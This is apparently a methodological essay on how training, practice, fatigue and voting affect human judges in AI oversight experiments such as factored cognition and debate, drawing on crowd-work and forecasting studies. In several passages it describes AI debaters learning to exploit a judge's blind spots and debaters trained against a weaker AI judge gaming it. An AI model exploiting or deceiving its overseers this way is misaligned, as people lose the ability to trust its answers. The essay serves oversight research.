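Reading expert solutions produced the best accuracy and cost the least of any form of training, excluding the expense of having an expert write them. The comparison with the control group is fairly trustworthy because almost the same share of workers finished in both groups. The other gains are harder to interpret. When workers had to solve practice questions first, only half as many finished, and those who did may have been more persistent from the start.

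The examples may have worked largely by showing workers how thorough they were supposed to be. Workers who read them rated the training 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task but only 3.25 for improving their ability to search. They also wrote longer accounts of their work than the control group (625 characters on average, against 492) and spent over a minute longer on each question. If the examples did work this way, a strict time limit like the 90 seconds in Ought's early sessions could remove much of the benefit.

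Workers who solved the practice questions and then saw an expert's solution improved very little overall. They did get better at avoiding one mistake, submitting the answer to an intermediate step as the final answer. On one question where this mistake was common, 84% of them were right, compared with 67% of the control group. But on the only question with no tempting intermediate answer, 26% of them were right, compared with 43% of the control group. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that these workers looked at what they had got wrong and didn't study the rest of the solution.

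Someone working on a decomposition tree could easily make the same mistake, by passing up the answer to a subquestion as if it settled the parent question. Correcting workers' practice answers might prevent this. But researchers who tested the training only on questions of that kind would overestimate how much workers had learned.

A second experiment tested whether workers could learn from each other without an expert. This would suit a project like Ought's, which had no settled strategy to teach. Workers who checked other workers' solutions, first a short one and then a long one, reached 59%, the same as a new group who read expert examples. Those who happened to get one medium-length solution and one long one reached 69%, but this figure is tentative because it comes from only 34 people, whom Doroudi and colleagues picked out after the experiment. In the first experiment, workers who checked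 longer solutions tended to do better work afterwards, but whether the solution was right or wrong made no clear difference.

These searches resemble factored generation in that a worker has to find the intermediate questions and put the answers together. The main difference is that one person saw the whole problem throughout. Nobody tried to mislead the workers, so the trial offers little evidence about how to train a judge.

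### Feedback and gates

Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues tested what feedback adds to instructions and examples in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*. In May 2011, they asked 207 Mechanical Turk workers to write reviews of six products they owned. All the workers read instructions and saw examples of good and bad work. One group got no feedback. Another assessed each of its own reviews against a checklist, with items such as whether the review compared the product with others. For a third group, an expert filled in the same checklist and added comments.

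An expert rated the reviews on a nine-point scale without knowing which group each came from. Ratings averaged 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with an expert's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. They rose by about a quarter of a point with each review in the self-assessment group and stayed flat in the group without feedback.

These averages cover only 49 of the 67 people who had no feedback, 36 of the 73 who had expert feedback, and 20 of the 67 who assessed themselves. Of the others, some left early, some had copied their reviews, and the expert didn't assess some in time. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that weak workers may have dropped out when they realised that someone would assess them. Dropout is less likely to explain the steady rise within the self-assessment group, because that rise is measured in the same people over time, but the 20 who chose to stay are a small and possibly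 unusual sample. Other crowd workers' ratings of the reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

The checklist is the part most likely to be useful for judging a dispute between two experts, which is a very different task from writing about a games console. Before choosing an answer, a judge could check whether they had read the sentence before each quotation and whether both experts had answered the question. Researchers should not use such a checklist to decide who is competent, because workers who assessed themselves gave their reviews an average of 7.9, while the expert gave the same reviews an average of 6.1.

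In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) used a method they call gated instruction, which combines feedback with tests that workers must pass. Workers read sentences and marked what each one stated about a person and a place, for example that the person was born there. They first did a tutorial that explained each mistake immediately and made them correct it before continuing. They then answered five questions with known answers, and anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave. During the real work, they were given further test questions, unannounced and less and less often, and could stay only if they got at least 80% of the latest ten right.

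They compared the results with labels that an earlier project collected for the same sentences without this training. On a sample of 200, the share of marked relations that were correct rose from 50% to 77%, and the share of true relations that workers found rose from 70% to 78%. The earlier project took a majority vote of five workers per sentence, so the improvement did not come from asking more people.

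The two projects used different workers at different times, without random assignment, and gated instruction both teaches workers and removes those who do badly, so these figures don't show how much the teaching contributed. Part of the gain may also come from learning the marking scheme, because the official guidelines count only what a sentence states directly. If a sentence says that someone works in a city, inferring that the person lives there is sensible but counts as an error.

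A decomposition study can have the same problem, because its researchers or experts decide what counts as the right answer. A tutorial could teach judges that a "positive" review means one that recommends the album, and accuracy would rise without anyone getting better at detecting lies. Otherwise, the task closely matches the work at a single node at the bottom of a tree, where a worker reads a short text without context and chooses between fixed options. The task does not test whether gated instruction helps people split a question.

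### Forecasting and the search for superjudges

The strongest evidence that a short course can improve difficult judgements comes from forecasting. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, then asked them to estimate the probability of world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The study covered 199 questions over two years. In the first year, 1,593 people were in the conditions testing training and teamwork.

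The most effective course lasted about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates where they could, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in the wrong outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

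Among people who worked alone in the first year, those without training had an average score of 0.44 in the first week of a question, and those who had taken the course averaged 0.40 (lower is better). In the last week, when everyone knew more, the scores were 0.31 and 0.29. The gains were modest, but they lasted through a tournament of about eight months and appeared again in the second year. Dropout, the main weakness of the crowd work trials, was low here (7% in the first year and 3% in the second).

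Training mattered most for forecasters who worked alone. In the second year, those without it were much less accurate than everyone else, including untrained forecasters in teams. This suggests that training could help in decomposition experiments, where the rules keep workers apart. The content of the course is also relevant to Ought's 2020 experiment, whose judges had to state probabilities.

But the forecasters differed from most hired judges. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests before they started. They could also look up anything they liked, reread the course and revise their forecasts until a question closed, whereas a judge who may read only 650 characters can do very little of this.

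*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes forecasting as a model for research on judges. Superforecasters, the best forecasters in a forecasting tournament, stayed accurate from year to year, used methods that other people could learn, and improved with practice and in teams. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, people so good at judging debates that an AI system trained to convince them would tell the truth. They suggested several forms of training, including peer review, tournaments and argument mapping, in which people diagram how the parts of an argument support each other.

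The tournament gives this idea some support. Mellers and colleagues put 60 of the best forecasters from the first year into five teams of twelve. In the first week of a question, these teams averaged 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams whose members had taken the course. In the last week, they averaged 0.07, compared with 0.16.

Talent is only one possible reason for the superforecasters' performance. They also worked with other excellent forecasters, had a flattering title, and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams made about 1.6. No group of equally good forecasters stayed in ordinary conditions for comparison. An organisation that wanted superjudges might therefore have to find talented people and also give them teams and time, and some decomposition protocols would allow neither teams nor the extra time.

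Judging debates differs more deeply from forecasting because AI debaters learn whatever persuades their judge, while world events do not adapt to the people who predict them. Superforecasters were therefore never tested against an opponent that had learned to exploit them. Irving and Askell point out that once researchers have chosen a judge, the debaters that matter are those that have learned to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Someone who sees through every human liar in an experiment may still have a blind spot that a trained system would find.

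Superjudges would also be harder to identify than superforecasters, because a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, while debate is meant for questions that nobody can check another way. Researchers would have to select and train judges on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Irving and Askell list this transfer of skill as an open question. They note that expertise often fails to transfer between fields, though the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over.

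### What to record

Another group can repeat a result from trained workers only if it can repeat the training, starting with the manual. Ought's list of strategies mentions versions 0.2 and 0.3 of claim validation, so its instructions changed even within one strategy. If half the judges in a study had read one version and half the other, the overall success rate would not show how well judges did with either. Researchers can avoid this by saving every version and logging which one each worker had read before each node.

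They also need to keep the examples in full. The expert solutions that Doroudi and colleagues used were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long, far longer than most workers' solutions, and their length may have helped make them effective. A replication that followed the same description but used two short examples could get a weaker result.

The interface workers use can matter more than the wording of their instructions. *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022) asked people to highlight the parts of film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. Six sets of instructions made no significant difference to how much people highlighted. When people could no longer drag the cursor to highlight several words at once, the typical share of text highlighted fell from 14.2% to 5.7%, even though they could still click on as many single words as they liked. A judge who picks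 out quotations might be just as sensitive to small changes in the software, so a copy of the interface belongs with the manual.

The record of feedback should include who gave it, what they said and when the worker saw it. In the product review trial, people who assessed themselves did so right after each review, while the expert's comments arrived one review later. This delay alone could explain why self-assessment seemed to work slightly better. It also matters whether workers had to correct their mistakes before continuing, as in gated instruction, or could ignore the advice.

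A pass mark means little without the number of questions, the number of attempts allowed and the share of people who failed, because two studies with the same 80% pass mark could end up with quite different judges. If workers must get at least eight out of ten test questions right, someone who is normally right 90% of the time will pass about 93% of the time, and someone who is normally right 70% of the time will pass about 38% of the time. A second attempt with ten new questions raises the weaker worker's chance of passing at least once to about 62%.

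## Practice and learning curves

Workers keep learning after they pass a qualification test. Someone who has judged fifty nodes usually works faster than on the first day, and perhaps more accurately. This improvement is called a practice effect, and a plot of performance against the number of tasks completed is called a learning curve. Because of practice effects, an experiment's result depends partly on when the researchers measured performance. Trials of new surgical operations have the same problem, since surgeons improve with practice.

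### What workers learn

Workers in a decomposition experiment get better at several things at once, including using the interface. In Mosaic, the web application Ought used for its 2018 sessions, participants had to learn that square brackets marked text for export and that they could pass part of a node's time budget to a subquestion. Workers also learn the subject matter, such as what album reviews are usually like. They learn to split questions, which includes knowing what a person without context can answer, and they get to know particular teammates, including whose work needs checking.

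A fair test should not require workers to learn an interface, or should at least let them finish learning it before their results count. Trouble with the software is not evidence of whether people can split a question, and it affects some protocols more than others, because someone answering alone may need only a text box.

A test of task decomposition should include workers' skill at splitting questions. Most adults have spent years answering reading questions on their own, but few have ever written a question for a stranger who can't see the text or ask what they meant. A test on beginners therefore compares their unpracticed question-splitting with their well-practiced reading.

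Whether to include subject knowledge depends on what the protocol is for. If the protocol is meant for judges who can't assess the subject themselves, growing familiarity undermines the test. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges become more familiar with a topic as they keep judging it, so researchers need a steady supply of unfamiliar questions.

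Familiarity with teammates is the hardest case. In HCH, every worker is a copy of the same person and would know their colleagues' habits perfectly. A team that has worked together for months is closer to that model than a group of strangers is. But its results don't show what newcomers could do under the same rules, which an organisation that hires and replaces workers would want to know.

Researchers can partly separate these kinds of learning by changing one thing at a time for practised workers. If accuracy drops when they move from album reviews to medical trials, some of their improvement probably came from knowing album reviews, provided the new texts are no harder. If accuracy drops when they get new teammates, some of the improvement came from knowing the old ones.

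### A comparison that reverses with practice

The best-known formula for a learning curve is the power law of practice:

T(n) = A + B·n^(−α)

T(n) is the time a worker takes on task number n. A is the time the worker would approach after unlimited practice, and B is how much longer than A the first task takes. The exponent α sets how quickly this extra time shrinks. If α is 0.5, n^(−α) is 1/√n, and a worker has to do four times as many tasks to halve the extra time. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) explained the law in *Learning by Chunking* with a model in which people gradually learn to handle several units as one.

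In an invented example, two groups work on the same kind of node. One group answers each node directly, which takes 10 + 5/√n minutes. The other splits each node into subquestions and combines the answers, which takes 6 + 20/√n minutes, including the work on the subquestions.

| Task number | Direct work (minutes per node) | Decomposition (minutes per node) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
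| 14 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 10.7 | 8.8 |

A study that stopped after five tasks would find decomposition slower. The curves cross where 15/√n = 4, at about the fourteenth task, after which decomposition is faster.

Longer studies can still mislead if they include the slow early tasks in the average. If each worker does twenty tasks, the average over all of them is 13.6 minutes for decomposition and 11.9 for direct work, but the average over the last five is 10.7 minutes for decomposition and 11.2 for direct work. The overall average doesn't favour decomposition until each worker has done 46 tasks.

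Accuracy can reverse in the same way, and it usually matters more than speed for an oversight protocol. Researchers can fit a similar curve to the error rate, but they need to look at both speed and accuracy, because a worker can also get faster by becoming careless.

### The dispute over the shape

The main alternative to the power law is an exponential curve, T(n) = A + B·e^(−rn), where r is the rate of learning. Each new task removes a constant share of the remaining time above A under the exponential curve, but a shrinking share under the power law. With α at 0.5, the power-law share is about 5% around the tenth task and 0.5% around the hundredth.

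Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, describe how the dispute developed. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments, on tasks from motor skills to problem solving, and found that the power law fitted better than the exponential in all 15. But they had averaged each experiment's data across participants. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to individual participants in 17 data sets and found that the exponential usually fitted better.

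Averaging across workers can make exponential learners look like power-law learners. Suppose two workers each start ten minutes above their eventual best time. With every task, one loses half of the remaining excess and the other loses a tenth. Their average excess falls by 30% with the first task but by only 12% with the sixth, because by then the quick learner has almost no excess left. The average therefore improves at a shrinking rate, as a power law predicts, even though each worker's own rate stays constant.

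Evans and colleagues reanalyzed the same 17 data sets with a method that accounted for some formulas being more flexible than others. An exponential form fit best in 15 of them. In 13, the best curve also included a delay, meaning that people improved slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. A short pilot study could fall entirely within such a delay, which might lead researchers to wrongly conclude that practice makes no difference.

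This evidence is indirect. It comes from tasks that took seconds, such as mental arithmetic, searching memory and pressing sequences of keys, and the analysis covered only the speed of correct answers. Splitting a question takes minutes and offers more room to discover a better method. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that performance can level off when people reach the limit of one method, then improve again when they find a new one. In another data set, on a difficult form of alphabet arithmetic, 71% of the practice records contained a sudden jump, and people sometimes slipped back to the slower method afterwards.

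Plateaus tend to disappear when people take breaks and learn the best strategy at the start, according to Evans and colleagues. Ought had no best strategy to teach, so its participants' learning curves were probably less smooth than laboratory ones.

The choice of curve affects predictions of how well experienced workers would do. In the invented example, decomposition takes 26.0, 20.1, 17.5, 16.0 and 14.9 minutes on the first five tasks. An exponential curve that levels off at 13.8 minutes comes within half a minute of all five numbers. It predicts that decomposition will never be as fast as direct work, which already takes less than 13.8 minutes by the second task. The power law predicts that decomposition will be faster than direct work after about 14 tasks. With ordinary variation from task to task, five tasks couldn't show which prediction was right.

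Even with more data, the two curves can be hard to tell apart by eye. Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, shows both fitted to the times someone took to do the same jigsaw repeatedly, and asks readers whether they can tell which is which. It is safer to keep measuring until workers have passed the point where the curves might cross.

### Mosaic, Relay and the case for a lasting team

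Ought ran seven Mosaic sessions in late 2018, about one a week, which let it watch people learn to split questions. The software's scheduler kept two people from working on the same node at once, spread the work evenly over the root questions, and made sure subquestions were answered before anyone returned to the parent question. Ought had planned to have a person do this scheduling, but that proved too difficult. In the second session, participants built five trees, one for each root question, and discussed strategy and problems in a chat.

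Because such discussions took up part of the time, even someone who attended all seven one-hour sessions would have had less than seven hours of practice. Ought was also improving the software in response to participants' suggestions, so if the last session had gone better than the second, the reason might have been that the participants had improved or that the software had.

Ought wanted a lasting group partly so that its members could improve their strategies together. Participants collected these strategies in a shared document over several sessions. Someone who joined late could read it and benefit from other people's practice, so a team can improve even when its members are new.

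Ought expected its participants to become reliable at SAT reading questions, but it didn't have enough finished trees to show this. To get more, it added "oracles", people with all the background information and no limits, who directly answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. The other participants then work on the more interesting nodes. This should help them learn, since they see how more trees turn out, but they also practise on an unusual selection of nodes.

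In Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns at a puzzle. Programmers working alone try to get as far as possible, and Relay players usually needed several attempts to learn that they did better by making a small contribution and leaving the work in good order for the next person. Ought thought that good players spent part of their turn restating the problem more simply, wrote tests for finished parts, and kept a task list that marked which jobs were ready to do and which were still too vague.

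Few players can have practiced enough to work this way, since they took fewer than three turns each on average, and a small number of regulars took many of the turns. Relay's low success rate therefore comes largely from people who were still learning to play.

Neither study published a measured learning curve. Ought's view that practice matters is credible, since its staff watched the sessions and some players took part repeatedly, but the reports don't show whether a person needs five nodes or five hundred to become good at splitting questions. Keeping the same team isn't enough to answer that question, because its members learn the software, the texts and the skill while getting to know each other, and a rising score could come from any of these.

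### When only the honest side has practised

Practice causes a different problem when participants play opposing roles. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, even though debaters with more practice would have learned to lie successfully. Irving and Askell add that specialists may be experts only in trying to tell the truth. A physicist, for example, has spent years learning to give correct explanations but may never have had to defend a wrong one at length.

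Irving and Askell had seen a version of this in their own game, in which two players see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, one honestly and one dishonestly. The judge sees only the rectangles the players draw and, at the end, a single pixel from each player. The honest player usually won in informal play. But a judge could also win by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent a consistent picture that fast. This made Irving and Askell wary of the result, since it might not carry over to a trained AI system.

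Michael and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a liar's skill matters. In experiments at New York University, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. In a debate, two experts who had read the story argued for different answers. In a consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The human experts included 12 members of the university's debating team. Judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did.

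GPT-4 was a weaker liar than the human experts, and this affected the comparison between debate and consultancy. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so a study that used only GPT-4 would have found no benefit from adding an opponent. Besides lying less well, GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the human experts did and often repeated quotations it had already used.

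The New York team gave debaters good reason to practise defending both right and wrong answers. Debaters argued for answers assigned at random, separate leaderboards ranked them in each role, and everyone learned the correct answer after each debate. Even so, Michael and colleagues say their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. Such missed chances are hard to spot in a transcript because someone has to think of the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

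Honest debaters also had room to improve. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. More practice for everyone could therefore raise or lower the judges' accuracy. Dishonest debaters often took longer over their speeches, which suggests that their job was harder, so they may need more debates than honest debaters to get close to their best.

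Irving and Askell suggest training debaters, letting them practise against each other and selecting those who win most often. This still can't rule out a better strategy that nobody has tried. AI debaters make long practice much cheaper. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a model learned by debating against itself, so both sides improved together, and judges became more accurate. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites later work in which training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Experiments with people can usefully check whether the honest side's advantage shrinks as the dishonest side gains experience. If it is still shrinking when the study ends, the final score is probably too optimistic.

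### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a run-in period, in which workers practise before their results count. In the invented example, 14 practice tasks with decomposition take each worker almost three and a half hours. For twenty workers that is about 69 hours, or roughly $1,700 at the $25 an hour Ought paid in 2019. This is more working time than all seven Mosaic sessions, and it only brings workers to the point where the two methods are equally fast. Researchers also have to fix the length of the run-in before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose a cut-off that favours their protocol.

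A fixed number of practice tasks leaves slow learners less prepared than quick ones, so researchers can instead let each worker practise until they reach a set standard. Of the two workers, the one who loses half of their excess time with each task would need 4 tasks to get within a minute of their best, and the one who loses a tenth would need 22. Paying for 22 practice tasks may be affordable with contractors, but crowd workers would often leave before finishing, and the study would then describe people who learn quickly or are very patient. Researchers should report how much practice each worker needed and how many gave up.

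When the same people try two protocols, whichever comes second benefits from practice with the first. Counterbalancing has half the workers use decomposition first and half use direct work first, which cancels out the practice effect only if both protocols benefit equally, and often they don't. Suppose practising decomposition makes later direct work three minutes faster, because people have learned to check one claim at a time, while practising direct work makes later decomposition only one minute faster. Averaged over both orders, direct work gains a minute and a half and decomposition gains half a minute, a one-minute bias in favour of direct work. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing the protocols using only each worker's first block, but this leaves out half the data. Counterbalancing also doesn't help if the study ends before the two protocols' learning curves cross.

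The direction of order effects can be hard to predict, as the New York experiments show. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. By June the judges had more experience weighing evidence, which should have helped them in consultancies, but some of the consultants had also had months of practice arguing for wrong answers. The researchers checked their findings with partial controls and attributed the uneven timing to limits on engineering, people's availability and their own foresight.

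Participants cannot carry over lessons from earlier tasks if each works only once. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each human participant judged a single debate, so the improvement in accuracy it reports was measured in people new to the task. Experienced judges might do better, or they might do worse if they had picked up bad habits.

Practice also uses up questions, because people can't fairly judge a question if they have already seen it or another question about the same text. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. The stories averaged almost 28,000 characters, so each new story meant a lot of reading for the debaters. The project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes five weeks of preparation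 before the main test with human judges, during which seven smaller experiments used 144 questions and collected 2,362 judgements, with a different set of questions each time. If the later questions happen to be easier, scores will rise without any learning, so researchers should assign questions to early and late positions at random.

Researchers can publish results by task number, stating how many judgements the worker had made before each one. This takes very little effort to record, but the figures for any single task are rough. If twenty workers are right 80% of the time, their measured accuracy on the fifth task has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Grouping ten tasks together reduces this to about three, if the judgements are independent, but a group that large could hide the early improvement.

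Dropout can distort these figures too. Suppose half the workers are right 60% of the time and the other half 80%, and none of them improves. If the weaker half leave after ten tasks, average accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, which looks like learning. Researchers can tell dropout from learning by plotting each worker's results separately, or by leaving out everyone who didn't stay to the end.

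## Fatigue, mistakes and disagreement between workers

Workers can also get worse over time. Someone who judges nodes for three hours without a rest may start to misread them. Someone who has judged the same kind of node for six weeks may be well rested but bored, and no longer look closely. Even an alert, interested worker may rush if there is a time limit or if pay depends on the number of nodes finished. Rest helps with tiredness, but boredom probably requires a change of work. Researchers can often prevent rushing by changing the time limit or the way they pay.

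According to the podcast Freakonomics, Britain's Industrial Fatigue Research Board first assumed, about a century ago, that fatigue limited what assembly-line workers could produce. Its psychologist, Stanley Wyatt, talked to the workers about their repetitive tasks and concluded that the real limit was boredom.

Ought's reports include remarks about haste but no measurements of tiredness or boredom. Measurements of these come from crowd work and are indirect evidence, since most crowd tasks are shorter and simpler than judging a node.

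### Months of the same work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of Mechanical Turk workers who produced training data about images over three to nine months. Some workers described parts of a picture in short phrases, some wrote questions and answers about pictures, and some checked those questions and answers. Hata and colleagues expected quality to fall. For each worker who had completed at least 100 tasks (roughly five to seven hours of work), they compared accuracy at the start and end of the worker's time on the task.

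| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and workers became about 25% faster at checking. (For descriptions and questions, accuracy is the share that a majority of other workers accepted. For checking, it is how often a worker agreed with the majority.)

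These figures would not show a decline in variety. Workers' phrases became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions ended up using much the same sentences for almost every picture. The sentences passed because they were true. A judge in a decomposition experiment could similarly ask the experts the same stock question in every dispute.

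Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were only doing the minimum needed to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a pass mark of either 96% or 70%, and showed only some of them their current rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences, so the stricter pass mark had little effect on how carefully people worked. But it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had the 96% pass mark and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below 96%.

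Workers were so consistent that their first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that everyone was average. Screening judges on so few tasks would be risky for work that takes long practice, because a person's first five attempts at splitting a question may not predict how well they do on the fiftieth.

The workers in this study could also leave whenever they liked, and they had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes. Anyone who got bored and left early is missing from the table. Because the table compares the beginning and end of each person's time on the task, it can't show whether accuracy dipped in the third hour of a long day.

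Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a steep decline in a group that looks more like a small team of contractors. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the same 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. They practised on 65 tweets and then worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa:

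κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of label pairs that match, and k is the number of possible labels, here five. Random labelling gives a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last, so two students chose the same label for about 94% of the tweets at first and 68% at the end.

Working faster doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most sharply in the fifth batch, after their speed had levelled off. Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which might mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

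The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Labels in later batches were more spread out over time, probably because of university deadlines and tests, and the researchers treat this scheduling as a major cause of the decline in agreement.

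Another possible explanation for the near-perfect early agreement is that the students talked to each other. They were supposed to work independently, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting in the same room. If so, the early agreement was too high, and the later figure is closer to what independent readers would produce. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", and for many tweets either label may be reasonable.

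Still, judging between two quotations is more like these students' work than like checking whether a picture shows a dog. Contractors who have promised a certain number of hours are also less free to leave when they get bored. Hata's reassuring result may therefore not apply to them, though three students are far too few to show how common such a decline is.

Researchers can watch for a decline with little extra work. If they randomize whether the honest answer appears first or second, they can spot a judge who keeps clicking the same side. They can also include nodes with known answers throughout each session and compare accuracy in the first hour with accuracy in the third.

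### Breaks, diversions and interruptions

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested whether short breaks make crowd workers continue for longer. They hired 270 people on Mechanical Turk to rate Wikipedia articles, match entries in a database, or identify what images showed. Each person had at least an hour of work available. A third had no breaks, a third were occasionally shown a comic, and a third could play a game in which they bet part of their earnings at fair odds.

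Breaks with a game or a comic both kept people rating Wikipedia articles for longer. If the published regression counts tasks completed, as seems likely, people rated about 5 articles on average without breaks, 16 with the game and 25 with the comic. In the database task, only the comic kept people working longer. In the image task, the game seemed to make people quit sooner, perhaps because an interruption is annoying when each item takes only a moment. That result was only just significant (p = 0.042) and was one of six comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Accuracy did not change significantly.

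*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), a later study by much the same team, returned to these three tasks. About every ten minutes, workers could play a dice game or read the next part of a story, or skip the diversion. *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the study, reports that either diversion raised retention on the Wikipedia task by about 20% and did not affect accuracy. In work with images, diversions drove workers away at first but kept more of them in the long run.

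Breaks may therefore help a decomposition project keep the judges it has trained, but neither study gives much reason to expect that breaks reduce mistakes. Workers in both studies could stop when they were tired, so breaks might help more with contractors who have agreed to work a full session.

*The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) looked at the order in which tasks reach crowd workers and the delays between them. Research in this area suggests that interruptions and delays slow people down. Decomposition trees often impose both on workers, because a judge may wait hours for the answer to a subquestion and then have to remember why it mattered. Sending each worker to a new tree every time limits what they can learn about any one tree, but it also makes them keep starting from nothing. If judges get slower during a session, some of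 the extra time may come from this switching rather than fatigue.

### Time limits and piece rates

After the 2018 sessions with 90 seconds per node, Ought became more optimistic about limiting text, for instance to 400 characters of input and 400 of output. Both kinds of limit force people to split a problem, but a text limit is much closer to the idea of factored cognition because it restricts what people can know rather than how long they can think.

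A time limit also penalises slow readers and typists. Under a 90-second limit, someone who needs 20 seconds to read a node has 70 left to think and write, while someone who needs 50 has only 40. Two groups that are equally good at splitting questions could therefore get different results.

A text limit with no time limit lets a judge puzzle over 400 characters for half an hour, and a success is then weaker evidence that short, easy pieces of work are enough. Researchers can record how long each node took and check whether the right answers depended on a few very slow judges.

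Time limits appeal to researchers who pay a flat fee per task because they make the hourly wage more predictable. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) mentions one earlier project that overpaid crowd workers by 168% because working times varied so much, and another that underpaid them by 16%. But time limits leave the risk with workers, who may get nothing on crowd platforms if they run out of time. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) found that workers lost a median of 4.5 minutes a day this way. Such experiences can make them hurry even when a new limit is generous. Deadlines also affect when people work. In *Running Out of Time*, Yin, Suri and Gray gave crowd workers more control over their time within a task and saw a dramatic change in when they worked.

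Piece rates, which pay a fixed amount per task, may not produce more work. *Pay It Backward* (Ikeda and Bernstein, 2016) found that paying crowd workers per task reduced their productivity. In Ought's 2019 game, piece rates would also have rewarded judges for choosing an answer without asking questions. Ought paid by the hour, which avoids this problem but gives people less reason to finish.

### From one mistake to a failed tree

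Even good judges who aren't tired or rushed sometimes misread a question. Ought concluded in 2019 that no amount of skill or training would prevent this, and that a malicious expert should never win just because one person made a mistake. It planned to use ensembling: giving the same node to several people and combining their answers, for example by a vote.

Large trees make occasional mistakes much more serious. Ought's unfinished tree had 42 subquestions and had already taken 195 assignments. Suppose a finished tree of 42 nodes gives the right answer only if every node is right. If each judgement has a chance e of being wrong and mistakes are independent, the chance of no mistakes is (1 − e)⁴². With a majority vote of three judges, a node is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.7% for e = 5%.

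| Chance that one judge is wrong | One judge per node | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43% | 95% | over 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 74% | 95% |
| 10% | 1% | 30% | 70% |

The percentages in the last three columns are the chances that all 42 nodes are right. One tree needs 126 judgements with three judges per node and 210 with five, so a project that struggles to finish trees at all may be unable to collect enough judgements to make them reliable.

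Slight fatigue could also matter here. In Hata's study, the accuracy of people describing pictures fell from 97.9% to 96.6%, which hardly matters for a collection of captions. In a 42-node tree without voting, the same drop would cut the chance of a faultless result from 41% to 23%.

Real trees can tolerate more mistakes, because a judge may ignore a wrong answer to a side question. But a malicious expert has a strong incentive to steer judges towards mistakes that affect the answer at the root.

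Voting also helps only if judges are right more often than not. A majority of three is right only about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, and it does worse than a single judge if each is right 40% of the time.

#### When judges make the same mistakes

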